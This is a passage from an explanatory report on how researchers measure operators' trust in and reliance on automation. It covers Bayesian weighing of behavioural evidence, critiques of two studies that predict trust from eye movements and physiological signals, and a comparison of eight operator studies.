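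The counts also show how much each remedy could achieve. If she looked at the map before all six of her correct rejections, she looked at it for 14 of the 20 wrong routes and rejected six of those 14. If she looked every time but was no better at spotting conflicts, she would still accept about 11 of the 20, reducing her over-reliance from 70% to about 57%.

None of these patterns directly shows how reliable she thinks the planner is. Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing measures of behaviour with self-reports, which few researchers do. After the session, the experimenter could ask her how many of the 100 routes she thinks were right. If she says 95, she overestimates the planner. If she says 80 and still accepted 14 of the 20 wrong routes, her belief about its overall reliability is correct, and workload or the display becomes a more likely explanation for her errors. She may still have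 misjudged when it fails, so the experimenter should ask separately about each kind of situation.

### How strong is the case for over-trust?

Researchers can use Bayes' rule to combine several uncertain signs:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the sign occurs among operators who over-trust the planner than among those who don't. Suppose earlier work suggests that 30% of operators over-trust it, so the initial odds that this operator does are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. She then accepts a wrong route without looking at the map. If 70% of over-trusting operators and 20% of the others would do this, the likelihood ratio is 3.5. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of 1.5, which is a probability of 60%.

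The operator also accepted the route within three seconds. If 80% of over-trusting operators and 40% of other operators would accept it that quickly, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds that she is over-trusting then rise from 1.5 to 3, which is a probability of 75%.

That second step overstates the evidence, because operators who don't look at the map usually decide quickly even if they don't over-trust the planner. The researcher should therefore take only the operators who didn't look, and compare how often those who over-trust the planner decide quickly with how often the others do. Suppose the rates are 90% and 80%. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.125, and a quick decision raises the probability of over-trust from 60% to 63%, not 75%.

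Counting each repeat of the same sign as separate evidence is a bigger problem. If the researcher multiplied the odds by 3.5 for each of the six advisories accepted without a look, the probability of over-trust would exceed 99.8%. But if all six occurred in the same busy 15 minutes, the workload could explain them all, and they would amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

The result also depends on figures that are hard to obtain. With a starting probability of 10%, the same ratios of 3.5 and 2 would give 44% instead of 75%. To estimate the ratios, researchers need to know which operators over-trust the planner, and they can't observe that directly. Experiments in which researchers tell people that the same automation is more or less reliable, and record how often each sign follows, can help. The calculation is most useful for showing which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

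### Software that infers trust from the eyes

Coding windows by hand is slow, and the results come too late to warn an operator during the task. Several research groups have therefore trained software to infer trust while people work.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, tried to detect miscalibrated trust directly. Ten people watched targets move across a map while an automated agent warned of suspicious ones near protected areas, and they accepted or rejected each warning. They completed 30 tasks at each of four reliability levels, from 50% to 90%, and the researchers told them the level beforehand. Every six tasks, they filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire, which the researchers converted to a score out of 100.

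The questionnaires left five tasks in every six without a trust score, so the researchers estimated the missing ones:

estimated trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Here α grows by a fixed amount each time the automation succeeds, and β grows by another fixed amount each time it fails. If α is 6 and β is 4, trust is 60%. A success that adds 1 to α raises trust to 64%, while a failure that adds 2 to β lowers it to 50%.

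In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022) used a driving simulator to predict drivers' trust in an automated car. Students played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself, and took over when prompted. Every 25 seconds, they rated their trust from 0 to 10. For one group, the car recognized all eight hazards, and for another it missed four of them. A third group received four false alarms but gave trust ratings about as high as the first group's, so the researchers left this group out of the model, leaving 37 people. They synchronized the recordings by time stamp and matched each rating to the recordings from the preceding 25 seconds.

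| | Wang and colleagues | Ayoub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Nine measures of fixations, saccades and pupil size | 17 measures of fixations, heart rate and skin conductance |
| Labels | Over-trust, calibrated trust or under-trust | Trust (a rating of 5 or more) or distrust |
| Algorithm | Two random forests | XGBoost |
| Validation | Trained on 80% of the data, tested on 20% | Ten-fold cross-validation |
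| Main results | Over-trust: precision 84%, recall 51%. Under-trust: precision 80%, recall 88% | Accuracy 81.6%, F1 score 89.1% |

A *random forest* combines the answers of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into ten parts, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

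When Wang and colleagues' software reported over-trust, it was right 84% of the time by their labels (its *precision*). But it found just over half of the over-trust cases (its *recall*) and classified most of the rest as calibrated. A warning system based on it would therefore give no warning in about half of the cases that matter most for safety.

Ayoub and colleagues' model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 89.1%. Always answering "trust" would score almost as well, at 87.8%, and be right 78.3% of the time, because 1,745 of the 2,229 ratings counted as trust. The published precision and recall imply that the model correctly classified only about 152 of the 484 cases of distrust, or 31%. The inputs do carry some information, because when the researchers used equal numbers of both kinds of rating, accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

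### Labels that contain the answer

Wang and colleagues assigned their labels by comparing the trust score with the automation's reliability. A score below 95% of the reliability counted as under-trust, and a score above 105% of it as over-trust. At 80% reliability, for example, a score between 76 and 84 counted as calibrated trust.

Suppose a person gives a trust score of 60 at every level of reliability. This rule would label her as over-trusting the automation at 50% and under-trusting it at 70%, 80% and 90%, though her attitude hasn't changed. Her eye movements may still vary with the automation's errors, as in the drone experiments, so the software could predict the label without detecting anything about her trust.

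The estimated scores make this worse, because the researchers calculated them from the same successes and failures that may have drawn people's eyes. The second random forest, which predicted the level of trust in the middle, calibrated category, also used the automation's reliability as an input. Calibrated scores lie within 5% of reliability by definition, so the forest could predict much of the score from reliability alone. Its high R² of 0.90 is therefore weak evidence that eye movements reveal trust.

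The correlations with the labels are another reason for caution. They reached 0.92 for changes in pupil size, about three times the average strength of the link between trust and looking in Patton's review. A difference this large suggests that the eye measures reflected something besides trust, perhaps the automation's reliability or the time spent on the task.

A trust score of 80 doesn't mean that a person expects the automation to be right 80% of the time, because some items on the questionnaire were about whether the system would act in the person's best interest or was risky to use. Researchers could ask people how many of the next ten warnings will be right and compare the answers directly with the system's reliability.

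Ayoub and colleagues avoided this comparison by predicting the trust ratings themselves, so their software can't detect miscalibration. If a driver's car has missed half of the hazards and she rates her trust at 3, she counts as distrustful, though her trust may be well calibrated.

Researchers might instead use the coded windows from the drone example as labels, but the labels have to come from records that the software doesn't use, such as the operator's own estimate of how often the planner is right. If a coder has labelled a window "over-trust" because the operator never looked at the map, software that receives gaze data will learn only the coder's rule.

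### New people and new tasks

Neither paper reports testing on people whose data were entirely excluded from training. Each driver in Ayoub and colleagues' model contributed about 60 ratings on average, so a random split would put nearly every driver in both the training and test sets. This matters because the most useful input was maximum heart rate, and resting heart rate varies from person to person. If a driver with a fast pulse usually rated her trust at 8, the model could learn to recognize her pulse and predict high trust without learning how trust affects heart rate.

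The direction of the heart-rate result adds to the doubt. Kohn and colleagues explain that researchers use heart rate because working with a trusted partner should reduce stress, so more trust should go with a slower pulse. Ayoub and colleagues found the opposite, and suggest that trusting drivers could ignore the road and concentrate on the game. That is possible, but software that recognizes individuals could produce a relationship in either direction.

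Researchers can test whether the software works for new people by training it on all participants but one, testing it on the person left out, and repeating this for each participant. Ayoub and colleagues also propose adapting the model to individual drivers. Researchers can reasonably use a driver's earlier data to do this, but they should test the model on a later drive, since two windows 25 seconds apart are likely to be similar.

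Ayoub and colleagues could test whether their model works under new conditions, starting with the 22 drivers in the false-alarm group, whom they left out of the model. If the model learned to detect trust, it should predict these drivers' ratings too. It may have learned to detect something else, such as enjoyment of Tetris, because high skin conductance went with high trust and the researchers suggest that people in the group without errors may have enjoyed the game more. A model that relied on that enjoyment would fail in a car without a game. Kohn and colleagues advise against relying mainly on skin conductance or heart rate until researchers have validated them better.

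Gaze measures may not transfer well either. Fixations on a Tetris tablet have no counterpart in most control rooms. Wang and colleagues used more general measures, such as the share of time spent in saccades, and interpreted a high share as a sign of uncertainty and under-trust. But Mumaw and Billman describe a similar measure, the *explore/exploit ratio*, which compares saccades and short fixations with long fixations. Aviation researchers interpret a high ratio as a sign of searching for information, and an operator may search simply because several new targets have appeared. Mumaw and Billman also cite evidence that short fixations may indicate skill, because expert pilots take in information faster. Software trained on novices might therefore classify an expert as distrustful.

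### The eight cases compared

The table compares the main records in each case, how researchers could tell whether reliance was correct, and what remained unclear.

| Operators | Records used | Standard of correct reliance | Main ambiguity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots choosing routes | Log, video, concurrent think-aloud | Judgement that one suggested route was poor | Whether pilots who didn't mention the forecast's uncertainty had considered it |
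| Process-control operators | Log of readings opened, questions after the last decision | The simulated fault | Whether people misread the evidence or forgot it afterwards |
| Airline pilots monitoring modes | Gaze, simulator data, questions about modes | The mode needed for the planned descent | Whether pilots missed the label or misunderstood it |
| Air traffic controllers | Log, agreement ratings, debriefings | Every advisory solved the conflict, but not necessarily in the best way | Whether a rejection showed distrust or a preference for another solution |
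| Drone operators | Gaze, trust ratings, detection of errors | The simulated targets | Whether longer looks showed distrust or extra correction work |
| Drivers of automated cars | Gaze, trust ratings, driving actions, interviews | Intervening when the car could not cope | Whether drivers looked less because of trust or because of other demands |
| Army aviators and railway signallers | Log or coded observation, questionnaires | None for individual decisions | Whether use reflected trust, workload, habit or rules |
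| Radiologists | Gaze, recall decisions, reading times | Biopsy or follow-up | Whether a narrower search was efficient or careless |

Measuring rates of over-reliance and under-reliance requires both right and wrong advisories, and a way to tell them apart. The controllers' experiment had no wrong advisories, so it could show how often controllers rejected workable advice but not whether they would have accepted dangerous advice. To judge the signallers' reliance, a researcher would need to know what would have happened to the trains if each signaller had left ARS alone.

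None of the experiments in the table tracked people's eyes while they thought aloud about advisories known to be right or wrong, as the operator does in the drone example. The closest was the Swedish study in which controllers commented on a replay of their own gaze, but its simulator gave no advice on how to solve conflicts. To collect all three records at once, researchers would need a task slow enough for people to talk, such as route planning or reading X-rays.
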